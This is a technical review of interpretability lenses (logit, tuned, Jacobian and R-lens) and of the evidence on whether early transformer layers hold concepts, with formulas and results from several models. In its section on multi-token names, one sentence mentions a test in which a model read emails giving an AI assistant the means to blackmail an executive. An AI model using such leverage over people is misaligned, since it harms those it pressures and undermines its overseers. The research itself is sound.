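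The results may differ partly because the models differ. Gupta and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Gurnee and colleagues tested a proprietary one. Neither group ran the other's test. The Pythia and Llama lenses are public, so it would be easy to remove $b_l$ from them and measure how much of the early-layer prediction of "the" comes from the hidden state. If Gurnee and colleagues initialized their matrix to the identity, as Belrose and colleagues did, a near-identity result could also mean that training stopped too early to improve on the starting point.

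When a corrected lens decodes an early layer as "the", it seems safest for now to treat the result only as a prediction of the model's output. "The" is a sensible guess when almost nothing is known about the sentence. The result doesn't establish that the layer's state contains that guess, because the guess may be stored in the lens.

The tuned lens's middle-layer readings have better support. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options (A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the lens's list in the first half of the model, and the model chose between them in the second half. To check this without the lens, they copied a state from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later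 ones. This switch happened at the layer the lens predicted in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, where the lens often ranked "neutral" near the top although it wasn't an option.

### How the Jacobian lens computes its correction

The Jacobian lens involves no training toward the output. It uses backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how much each internal number affects a result. Gurnee and colleagues build the lens as follows:

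1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the hidden states at every layer.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final state and backpropagate from it, at all positions at once. For each coordinate of an earlier state, this gives the effect of a small change on the chosen coordinate, summed over the same position and all later ones.
3. Average the results over positions. This gives one row of a matrix for each layer. Repeat for every other coordinate of the final state to fill in the remaining rows.
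4. Do the same for 1,000 texts and average the matrices.

The result for layer $l$ is

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the early state and $t'$ the position of the final state that it affects. To read a state, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

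$$\text{Jlens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, the derivative of the later layers is exactly the quarter turn, so the Jacobian lens reads the state correctly without any comparison with the output.

Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction in layer $l$ corresponding to one token. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to swap "spider" for "ant". *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls their use in interventions a main advantage over the logit lens and the tuned lens.

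The lens averages over many prompts because the derivative on a single prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing with that word in the sentence. Averaging should keep the general tendency. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that averaging over positions selects effects that don't change from one position to the next. The lens's directions in several open models were more consistent across positions and contexts than random ones. In Qwen3-14B, though, directions from principal component analysis, a standard way of finding where data vary most, were equally consistent after the first five. A lens that averages over positions would tend to miss information that matters only for the next word or two, and such information may be common in early layers.

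Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the recipe on Sonnet 4.5, varying whether the derivative includes changes in attention patterns and whether it counts effects on the current position, later positions or both. They found that these choices made little difference. Their default stops just before the last layer because including that layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings.

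### Where a single matrix breaks down

Suppose the later layers in the two-dimensional example turn the state clockwise in half of all contexts and counterclockwise in the other half. The two matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their average is zero. The Jacobian lens then gives all three tokens the same probability for every state, even though the state and the context together determine the answer. A tuned lens has the same limitation, since it also uses one matrix per layer. Real models are less extreme, but the variation between contexts that Lee and colleagues measured at layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B suggests that the problem is serious in early layers.

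Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe the error more generally. Let $f(h)$ be the average final state, over the current and later positions, that follows from a state $h$. The best linear approximation to $f$ over all the states that occur has the slope

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

which is the ordinary least-squares answer. The Jacobian lens uses the average of the local slopes instead. By a result known as Stein's lemma, the two are equal if the states follow a Gaussian distribution.

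The function may be so curved that even the best linear approximation is poor, and the states may be far enough from Gaussian that the average slope isn't the best one. Massive activations are one obvious departure from a Gaussian. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B, found that they shrink in layers closer to the output, and propose that this is why the lens fails in early layers. Their combined error is harder to interpret because it adds the squared error of an output to the squared error of a slope, which have different units.

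The least-squares approximation also has a constant term, as does the tuned lens ($b_l$), but the Jacobian lens leaves it out. The omission probably explains part of why the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly, since a constant can account for how common each word is.

One proposed improvement is to average only the strongest position pairs. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs carries most of the influence of early states on final ones, so they rebuilt the lens from those pairs. They scored it by counting the readings, across all layers and positions, that had a known intermediate concept among the top ten tokens. The average score rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they kept the strongest 20% of pairs, was 22.0 with 10%, and fell to 16.5 with 1%. The score didn't improve on multi-step questions. Because it combines all layers, it can't show whether early readings improved.

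*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the eight resulting matrices using a weight for each. This would help in the example with two opposite turns if the states from the two kinds of context fell into different clusters.

### Three lenses on known intermediate concepts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's next output. The sets cover multi-step questions, associations, questions in several languages, order-of-operations arithmetic, rhyming poetry and words with typos. Every concept is a single token, and the researchers chose in advance which position to check for it.

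A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first.

The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token was a period or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

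Because pass@k counts a hit at any layer, it can't show that a lens reads early layers better. A lens that finds "Mars" only at 70% of the network's depth scores the same as one that finds it at 40%. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses' readings layer by layer on ordinary text to see where they differ.

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | What the lenses show |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | All three give noisy or uninformative readings, and no two agree |
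| about 38–58% | The Jacobian lens begins to show intermediate concepts, but the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| about 62–92% | The logit lens shows them too and increasingly agrees with the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens keeps predicting the output |
| last few layers | All three show the next token |

The Jacobian lens thus helps mainly in a band covering about a fifth of the network. On the Mars question, it returned "color" near the start of this band, then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice, because it captures much of the same content in the layers where it works.

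In the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens's scores roughly followed a bell curve, as random noise would, without the few high values that a clear reading produces. Its directions for different tokens also lay within a small part of the available space, which would make the tokens hard to tell apart. Similarly, in an exploratory analysis of Gemma-4-31B, almost all of the strongest early directions slightly raised the scores of a huge number of tokens. These observations can't show whether early states lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them.

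After that point, the lens can reveal intermediate steps in a model's computation, as it did in one example from Claude Opus 4.5. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model correctly answered 49. The intermediate results 21 and 42 were missing from the Jacobian lens's lists through roughly the first third of the network. The lens first ranked 21 at the top at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used these values at about the depths the lens indicated.

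#### Which directions does the model use?

A lens can list the right word even if its direction for that word isn't the one the model uses in its computation. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by removing each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the state and measuring how far the output distribution moved. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction moved the output about twice as far as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

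This test somewhat favors the Jacobian lens, because its directions are defined as those along which a change affects later outputs. Swaps are a more demanding test, because they succeed only if the model gives the specific answer the new concept implies. Swaps with the Jacobian lens succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

However, swaps work better for some concepts than for others. In another experiment, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, such as asking for a country's capital or continent. The model gave the implied answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly before the swap. Either the model handles small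 numbers differently, or the lens's directions for them are wrong.

#### The ranking reverses for next-token prediction

The tuned lens matched the model's next-token distribution best at every depth. The Jacobian lens matched it worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage, since they designed the lens to show what the model might output later rather than its next token.

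That is reasonable, but it makes the method harder to test. If a poor next-token score doesn't count against the lens, researchers need another known answer to check it against. The six prompt sets provide one only for single-token concepts that the researchers already expected.

### The failure on GPT-2

The clearest negative result comes from the independent replication on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, where the logit lens did better than the corrected lens at all but one of the layers tested. The replication's implementation seems sound. Setting the corrected lens's matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network to within one part in a million.

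The first test used 60 new prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 across all layers.

Part of the logit lens's success was due to word frequency. The constant that GPT-2's final normalization adds to each token's score had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Without that constant, the logit lens's median rank for the right token at the first layer tested worsened from 43 to 910. The Jacobian lens still did worse, going from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give a rank of about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens ranked the right tokens lower than chance would, which suggests a systematic distortion and not just noise.

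Outlier dimensions may be the source. One variation of the replication kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, and the Jacobian lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The lens had done well by guessing common tokens, which the ranks alone would not have shown. The entries that were kept belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

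In the replication, leaving out the first tokens of each text, where GPT-2's states tend to be extreme, helped most. Leaving out 16 tokens improved the average of the early layers' median ranks from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The Jacobian lens still did worse in the comparison at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement on Sonnet 4.5 from excluding the first few tokens, so GPT-2 seems to be more sensitive to them.

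A separate engineering analysis of GPT-2 Medium points in the same direction. It found that the strongest directions in the matrix had about ten times the gain of the path that carries the state forward unchanged, and that they favored punctuation and grammatical words. The proposed remedy was to add a multiple of the identity:

$$(J_l + \lambda I)\,h_l = J_l h_l + \lambda h_l$$

At layer 12 of 24, a mixture of the Jacobian lens and the logit lens scored 0.294 for agreement with the model's next-token predictions, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens alone. The difference is small, and some of the analysis's measurements used only 32 samples.

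The next-token result is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens by itself, because Gurnee and colleagues also report a loss on that measure. The replication's other test is harder to dismiss. It measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens that actually followed, up to five positions ahead, which should suit a lens that averages over effects on later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens was 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens at every distance, which means it gave the right token a probability thousands of times lower.

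In GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the shortest distance to 7.3 at the longest. That is still a large loss, but smaller than in GPT-2 Small, so the lens didn't get worse with size on this measure.

There is still reason for caution, because the replication didn't look for intermediate concepts, which Gurnee and colleagues mainly claim the lens is good for finding. The words that follow in a text are mostly common ones, and a log-probability measure heavily penalizes a lens for confidently favoring the wrong words. A lens could therefore score badly and still rank an intermediate concept near the top.

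Sample size is a less likely explanation. The replication averaged over 30 texts and later 150, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but the result hardly changed from 30 to 150. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens found intermediate concepts better than both other lenses even when averaged over only 10 texts. The replication is therefore good evidence that the plain recipe predicts text badly in GPT-2, but it gives no direct evidence about whether the recipe finds intermediate concepts there.

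### Results on Qwen, Gemma and other open models

Results are more favorable for larger open models. *JLence*, a code repository that reimplements the method, tested two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma-2 models on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The table gives the rank of "Paris" in the full vocabulary, counting from zero.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens in the middle layers | Logit lens noisy until |
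|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 in layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 in layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | about layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 in layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0 at layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | layer 31 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, "France" ranked first at layer 6, about a fifth of the way through. So the boundary at one third in Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to every model.

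This is only one prompt, and it is not ideal because "Paris" is the model's answer rather than an intermediate concept. "Paris" is also so closely associated with the Eiffel Tower that it could appear without any reasoning about France. The ranks of "France" are more informative, and in Gemma-2-9b it stayed in the top three from layer 25 to layer 40. Word frequency is unlikely to explain these results, since "Paris" and "France" are much rarer than the filler words that produced the false success on GPT-2.

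*JLence* also checked next-token predictions, and the results seemed to depend on model size. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens's top token matched the model's 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens matched 11–14% of the time and the logit lens 6–8%, but the logit lens moved ahead again closer to the output. The Jacobian lens doesn't always lose on this measure, so its design alone can't explain its loss on GPT-2.

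The causal results were mixed. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, as it had on Claude. But when *JLence* applied the same swap to questions about Germany, where the answers should have stayed the same, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9b often changed them too. In Gemma, "Berlin" had a probability of 0.58 before the swap, and "Beijing" had 0.72 after it. Gemma's direction for "France" seems to represent something closer to "European country". Only Qwen2.5-7B kept its answers about Germany.

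*JLence* also failed to reproduce the separation between tasks that Gurnee and colleagues found with Spanish passages. On the open models, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed both the model's answer about the language and the language in which it continued the passage. In Gemma-2-9b, removing the 40 strongest directions of the Jacobian lens reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing 40 random directions reduced it by 32%. These results could differ from Gurnee and colleagues' because of model size, or because *JLence* didn't use Anthropic's procedure for choosing which directions to remove.

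Very small models may contain little that the lens can detect. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, ran a test like Anthropic's on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens, but both scored close to zero on the two hardest sets. The Jacobian lens scored 0.039 on poetry and 0.053 on associations, compared with 0.031 and 0.003 for the logit lens. Its advantage again came mainly from a band of middle layers.

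### Correcting the derivative for early layers

The Jacobian lens also has a flaw that doesn't come from averaging. A derivative gives the effect of a small change to a state, but the lens multiplies it by the whole state. For a linear network this makes no difference. For a transformer it does, and three components show why:

- Normalization ignores the overall size of its input, so making a state 1% longer changes nothing downstream of it. The derivative in the direction of the state itself is therefore zero, as if the state contributed nothing through that layer.
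- Many models use an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a gate between 0 and 1. At $x \approx -1.28$ the function outputs −0.28, but its slope is zero, so the derivative gives this input no credit for the output.
- The multilayer perceptrons of most current models multiply two signals $a$ and $b$, both of which come from the same state. Adding up each signal times its derivative gives $2ab$, twice the actual output.

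These errors recur in every layer between the reading and the output, so readings from early layers have the most. Averaging over many contexts changes their size, but there is no reason to expect it to remove them.

The R-lens, which Blank and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the ordinary derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing credit for an output among the inputs. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the documentation for a set of ready-made lenses, the R-lens treats the normalization's scaling factor and the gate in SiLU as fixed numbers, and halves the credit each signal gets when two are multiplied. At $x \approx -1.28$, where SiLU's ordinary derivative is zero, its coefficient is then 0.22, and multiplying that by the input gives the correct output. Only the backward computation changes, so the model runs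 exactly as before.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports that the R-lens returned fewer irrelevant tokens than the Jacobian lens and showed some intermediate concepts at earlier layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* adds causal evidence that removing the R-lens's directions for intermediate concepts affected the model more than removing the Jacobian lens's. The R-lens also sometimes showed concepts that the Jacobian lens missed at every layer, especially concepts that appear only in early layers. Most concepts appear again later, so these are unusual, and the post mainly recommends the R-lens for tracking how a computation develops from layer to layer. But where the R-lens does find such a concept, the Jacobian lens's noise at that layer was at least partly due to the lens itself, not to a lack of information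 in the model's state.

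## Do early layers hold anything that could be put into words?

Early layers hold some content that could be put into words, at least the identity of the word the model is reading, and the logit lens often misses it. Researchers still disagree about whether early layers also hold concepts the model has to work out, such as "Mars" in the question about the planet's color. The R-lens finds a few associated concepts very early, while other evidence suggests that most of the model's conclusions form later.

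### Two explanations for an unreadable layer

The concept may be absent from an early layer because the model hasn't computed it yet, or it may be present in a form the lens can't decode.

Everything a model concludes from a prompt follows from the prompt's tokens and the model's weights, so the token "sushi" already determines "Japan", even though its starting vector may not represent Japan in any useful way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define absence narrowly. On their account, early states have no verbalizable content that is both linearly accessible, meaning that a weighted sum of coordinates could detect it, and causally relevant, meaning that later layers use it.

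If a concept is present in early layers but unreadable, a better lens should find it earlier, and exchanging it there for another concept should change the model's answer. If the concept is absent, neither should happen. Under both explanations, the state at a position can't contain anything from the rest of the prompt before the first attention step.

### Evidence that concepts form later

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons to expect little in early layers. The hidden state has passed through too few attention layers to contain much context, and earlier research places a model's factual knowledge mostly in the multilayer perceptrons of its middle layers. A concept that depends on looking up a fact, such as "Mars", would then not appear until those layers.

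In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that early layers combine token fragments into words and names, which they call detokenization. In their account, the model then builds features of the text, turns these into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the prediction.

To test the account, they deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighboring ones, and compared the outputs on text from the Pile, a large training dataset. After most deletions and swaps, the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged performance and left the model extremely uncertain about the next token. Attention in early layers also went disproportionately to the previous five tokens, as expected if these layers join neighboring fragments. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language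 Models* (2025) found a similar preference for nearby tokens in GPT-2's first-layer attention weights, without running the model on any text.

This is only indirect evidence that concepts are absent. Early layers could compute other things while joining fragments, and Lad and colleagues mostly cite earlier work for the joining. They also report little progress toward a prediction before the halfway point, but they measured progress with the logit lens, which would miss any progress it can't decode. A result from Curth and colleagues has the same problem. In their family stories, the logit lens began to return family relations about two-thirds of the way through every model, which they link to the stages Lad and colleagues describe. That depth may depend as much on the lens as on the models.

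#### The first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens's behavior changed markedly at about 38% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. Before that point, the lens's top token at one position was hardly more likely than chance to be the top token at neighboring positions. After it, the same token often persisted across positions, as a topic or an intermediate result would be expected to. They also tried to reconstruct each state from a few of the lens's token directions. In the first third of the layers, these directions did no better than random ones. In later layers, a median of about 25 were useful.

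Another comparison used only the lens's directions, without any states. For each layer, the researchers calculated how similar every token's direction was to every other token's, then compared these patterns between layers. The layers fell into an early block covering roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short final one. Directions in the early block were organized differently from those in later layers. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the analysis sampled only 25 layers, and in some models the change was more gradual.

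All of these measurements use the Jacobian lens, so they could all result from the lens failing in early layers. Some evidence suggests that the blocks also depend on the choice of lens. When *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* repeated the comparison on Qwen3.6-27B, the Jacobian lens gave four or five blocks and the R-lens gave two or three. The two lenses differed most in early layers.

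### Mixing two countries

To find out whether the boundary at 38% exists in the model and not just in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an input halfway between two words. They took 16 pairs of countries with single-token names and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In place of the country's starting vector, they inserted a mixture of two:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

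If B is Peru and A is Japan, $\alpha = 0$ gives Peru, $\alpha = 1$ gives Japan, and $\alpha = 0.3$ gives a vector that is 30% Japan and 70% Peru. No real text produces such a mixed vector. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the hidden state at that position in every layer.

They then measured how far each state lay along the line from the pure Peru state to the pure Japan state at the same layer. In symbols, with $h_l(\alpha)$ for the state at layer $l$, this is

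$$s_l(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_l(\alpha)-h_l(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_l(1)-h_l(0)\big)}{\|h_l(1)-h_l(0)\|^2}$$

which is 0 for pure Peru and 1 for pure Japan. No lens is involved.

In early layers, the share roughly matched the mixture, so an input that was 30% Japan gave a share of about 0.3. From about 38% of the network's depth, the share stayed close to 0 or 1, meaning that the model represented one country instead of a mixture, and it jumped between the two at a threshold value of $\alpha$.

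The change was more gradual than it looks from the single figure. The researchers measured how much $\alpha$ had to increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%, which would be 0.8 if the response were perfectly proportional. The required increase fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth, so the model begins to settle well inside the supposedly empty first third.

They also looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. An average share of 0.5 could mean that every state is undecided, or that half have settled on one country and half on the other. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5, so the states were undecided. About halfway through the network, the shares for the part of the state along the lens's directions had mostly split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while those for the rest of the state often remained in between. Somewhat later,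 the shares for both parts had split.

The experiment shows that something changes in the model itself at about the depth where the Jacobian lens becomes readable, but it doesn't show that earlier states lack concepts. By this measure, an unmixed Peru input is fully "Peru" at every layer, and any nearly linear processing would respond to mixtures proportionally, whatever the state contains.

The lens's readings in this experiment also suggest that the first third of the layers isn't completely empty. Neither country ranked high at the very start, but within a few layers the lens began to show the country for unmixed inputs. For the most ambiguous mixtures, it showed a country only around 38% of the way through the layers. So the lens can sometimes read a concept in early layers, at least when the prompt names it at that position.

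### Words that models assemble in the first few layers

Research on detokenization provides the best evidence that early states contain content the logit lens misses. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Tokens to Words* that models have an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They took 10,000 English words that Llama2-7B splits into several tokens and shuffled the tokens to make nonsense words. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish the real words from the nonsense words based on the hidden state at the last token. Its accuracy was near chance in the first few layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13 of 32. At the second-to-last token, accuracy reached only 61%, so the classifier was probably detecting complete words and not just tokens that often occur together.

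In another experiment, they split words that are normally a single token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the state at "ts" came to resemble "cats". They modified the logit lens to compare the state with the model's input embeddings instead of the rows of $W_U$, because they wanted the current word and not a prediction of the next one. From layer 8, a quarter of the way through, this usually returned the original word, and at layer 15 it did so more than 80% of the time. Llama 2 uses separate input and output matrices, so the ordinary logit lens could return nonsense for the same states.

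Words without a token of their own have no row in either matrix. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words by inserting the last token's state into a prompt to repeat the word. The model reproduced all the word's tokens in 64% of cases when the state came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer. They suggest that these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, but the method may instead have failed to read them.

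*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) shows that this early assembly affects what the model does later. Llama2-7B handles "po" + "or" well, in that its state near the end of the network closely resembles the one for the unsplit word "poor". It handles "err" + "or" badly. The researchers copied the output of attention in layer 1, the model's second layer, from a successful run into a failed one with the same last fragment. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and the successful word. So with "error" as the input, the model's late state moved toward "poor". The same copying between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

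A vocabulary lens would barely detect this signal. In the three attention heads that produce most of it, the output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the word being assembled. The layer's multilayer perceptron then combines this weak signal with the last fragment. An early state can therefore contain information that largely determines which word the model reads, even though the lens would probably not rank any recognizable word first.

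Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, all within the first 6–30% of the layers. Most models needed one to five layers, while those that encode token positions with an older method, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. So some models finish assembling words long before the depth at which the Jacobian lens became readable in Sonnet 4.5.

#### Do the original tokens disappear?

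Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for signs of the same process in the information that early layers seem to lose. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token and its neighbors from a hidden state. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole.

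To check this, they searched text for sequences with the same drop in accuracy. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia were multi-token words or named entities, but in Llama-3-8b only 5% were. They point out that some of the rest, such as "gold medalists", were also plausible units, and that nobody has a correct list to compare against.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word. From a single state at layers 5 to 7, the same Llama 2 model could often write out every token of a word, so the information needed to recover them must have survived. It was probably stored as the identity of the word, which later layers can convert back into tokens. So when a linear probe stops working, as when a lens returns noise, the information may be gone or may be stored in a form the method can't read.

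### Associations and probes

The words in these studies all come from the prompt, but *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports early readings of words that do not appear in it. At the token "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens returned "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not return it until layer 14. At "Jordan", in the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens returned "basketball" at layer 4 and the Jacobian lens at layer 20. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never showed the word there.

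The post concludes that the claim that early layers have nothing to show is "clearly false". Its causal test supports this for some models. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate concept from only the first half of the layers usually reduced accuracy much more than removing the other lenses' directions. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smallest models also showed no improvement in readings.

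This is good evidence that the early layers aren't completely empty, but it covers the first half of the layers, not just the first third. The loss of accuracy could come entirely from the later part of that half, where the Jacobian lens also works. The clearest early readings are also words closely associated with a word at the same position. The vectors for "sushi" and "Japan", for example, may simply be similar from the start, so these readings don't show that the model has carried out a step of reasoning by layer 2.

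The post also estimated how early a lens could succeed by training linear probes to distinguish ten concepts in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and finding the first layer where they reached at least 99% accuracy. The R-lens usually first succeeded closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens did, and for landmarks it succeeded before that layer. But a probe can separate ten athletes by their names alone, without any information about their sports.

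Probes can find properties that a lens misses, even at depths where the lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the past tense from the average difference between states for past-tense and other sentences, then removed the part along the Jacobian lens's strongest directions. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, a past-tense sentence raised this probe's value by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. When they asked the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose in the list and the probe's value hardly changed. If the lens can miss the tense of a sentence in its best layers, its failure to show something in early layers is weak evidence that the thing is absent.

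#### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

Suppose a state has two coordinates, (x, y), and the later layers multiply y by zero. A probe can read y perfectly, but changing y cannot affect the output. Training a probe requires labels and a state that varies with them, and neither depends on the later layers. The state varies with many properties of the input, including some that the model does not use.

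A probe can also supply part of the answer itself, just as a second language model can if it has already learned Michael Jordan's sport. The probe may learn from its labels which sport goes with each name, and testing it on athletes outside the training set would reveal this.

The model uses tense, because it continues past-tense passages correctly. But as with the Spanish passages, it may rely on a different part of the state from the one the probe reads. Only a causal test along the probe's direction could show whether the model uses that direction.

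### An experiment that could decide

Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the first third of the model's layers is really empty or only looks empty through the lens. Early layers may compute only low-level features of the text, or they may hold concepts in a geometry that an average effect on distant final layers can't capture. Yan and colleagues' analysis of the lens's errors makes the second possibility plausible but doesn't show that early layers hold such concepts.

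Early layers probably hold some concepts but not others. They contain word identities and some close associations, but are much less likely to contain a result such as 42 in the arithmetic example, which depends on first computing 21.

A decisive experiment would identify concepts by their effects on the model's answers instead of reading them through a lens. One test case is the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Copying the whole early state at "webs" into a question about ants would prove little, because later layers could still work out "spider" from the copied word. Researchers could instead train a small set of directions at each layer so that swapping the state's components along them between spider and ant questions changes the answer from 8 to 6. They would then test the directions on descriptions that share no words with the training examples, and on other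 questions about the same animals, to rule out directions that merely encode "webs" or "8".

If these exchanges worked at 15% of the network's depth, where the Jacobian lens returns noise, the concept would be present and the lens would be failing to read it. If they worked only from about 38%, as the lens's readings suggest, the noise would be better explained by the concept being absent from earlier layers. The concept could still be there, though, because the training might fail to find directions that exist, or the early representation might not be linear.

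## Which concepts can a list of tokens not express?

Even in the middle layers, where the lenses work best, a list of tokens breaks up names longer than one token and doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to each other. It also often omits properties that the model uses but is unlikely to output as words, such as the tense of a sentence. Newer lenses that return whole words or phrases solve some of these problems.

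### Names longer than one token

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a question whose unstated middle step was photosynthesis, the closest token the Jacobian lens returned was "phot". In another test, the model read emails that gave an AI assistant the means to blackmail an executive, and the lens returned "black". A reader has to guess the rest of the word, and the guess can be wrong. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports the same token, "black", in Llama-3.1-8B when the unstated concept was a black hole.

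Researchers can't simply compute one more Jacobian-lens direction for "photosynthesis". If a word consists of the tokens $t_1$ and $t_2$, the log-probability that the model writes it after a text $x$ is

$$\log P(t_1 t_2 \mid x) = \log P(t_1 \mid x) + \log P(t_2 \mid x, t_1)$$

The lens's direction for "phot" covers the first term. The second term depends on a run in which the model has already written "phot", so the ordinary texts used to build the lens don't provide it.

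Averaging the directions of a word's tokens doesn't work well either, since it gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction. Gong and colleagues tested averaging on 500 words that are single tokens, so that the lens had a correct direction for each. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and looked for the direction closest to the average of the two pieces. The closest direction was the correct one for 23% to 67% of the words, depending on the model.

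Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of length with 126 multi-step questions whose middle steps were concepts with names one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens usually ranked single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as the names got longer. The researchers also swapped the middle step in 112 pairs of questions, 53 with single-token concepts and 59 with longer ones. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions worked much less often for the longer names.

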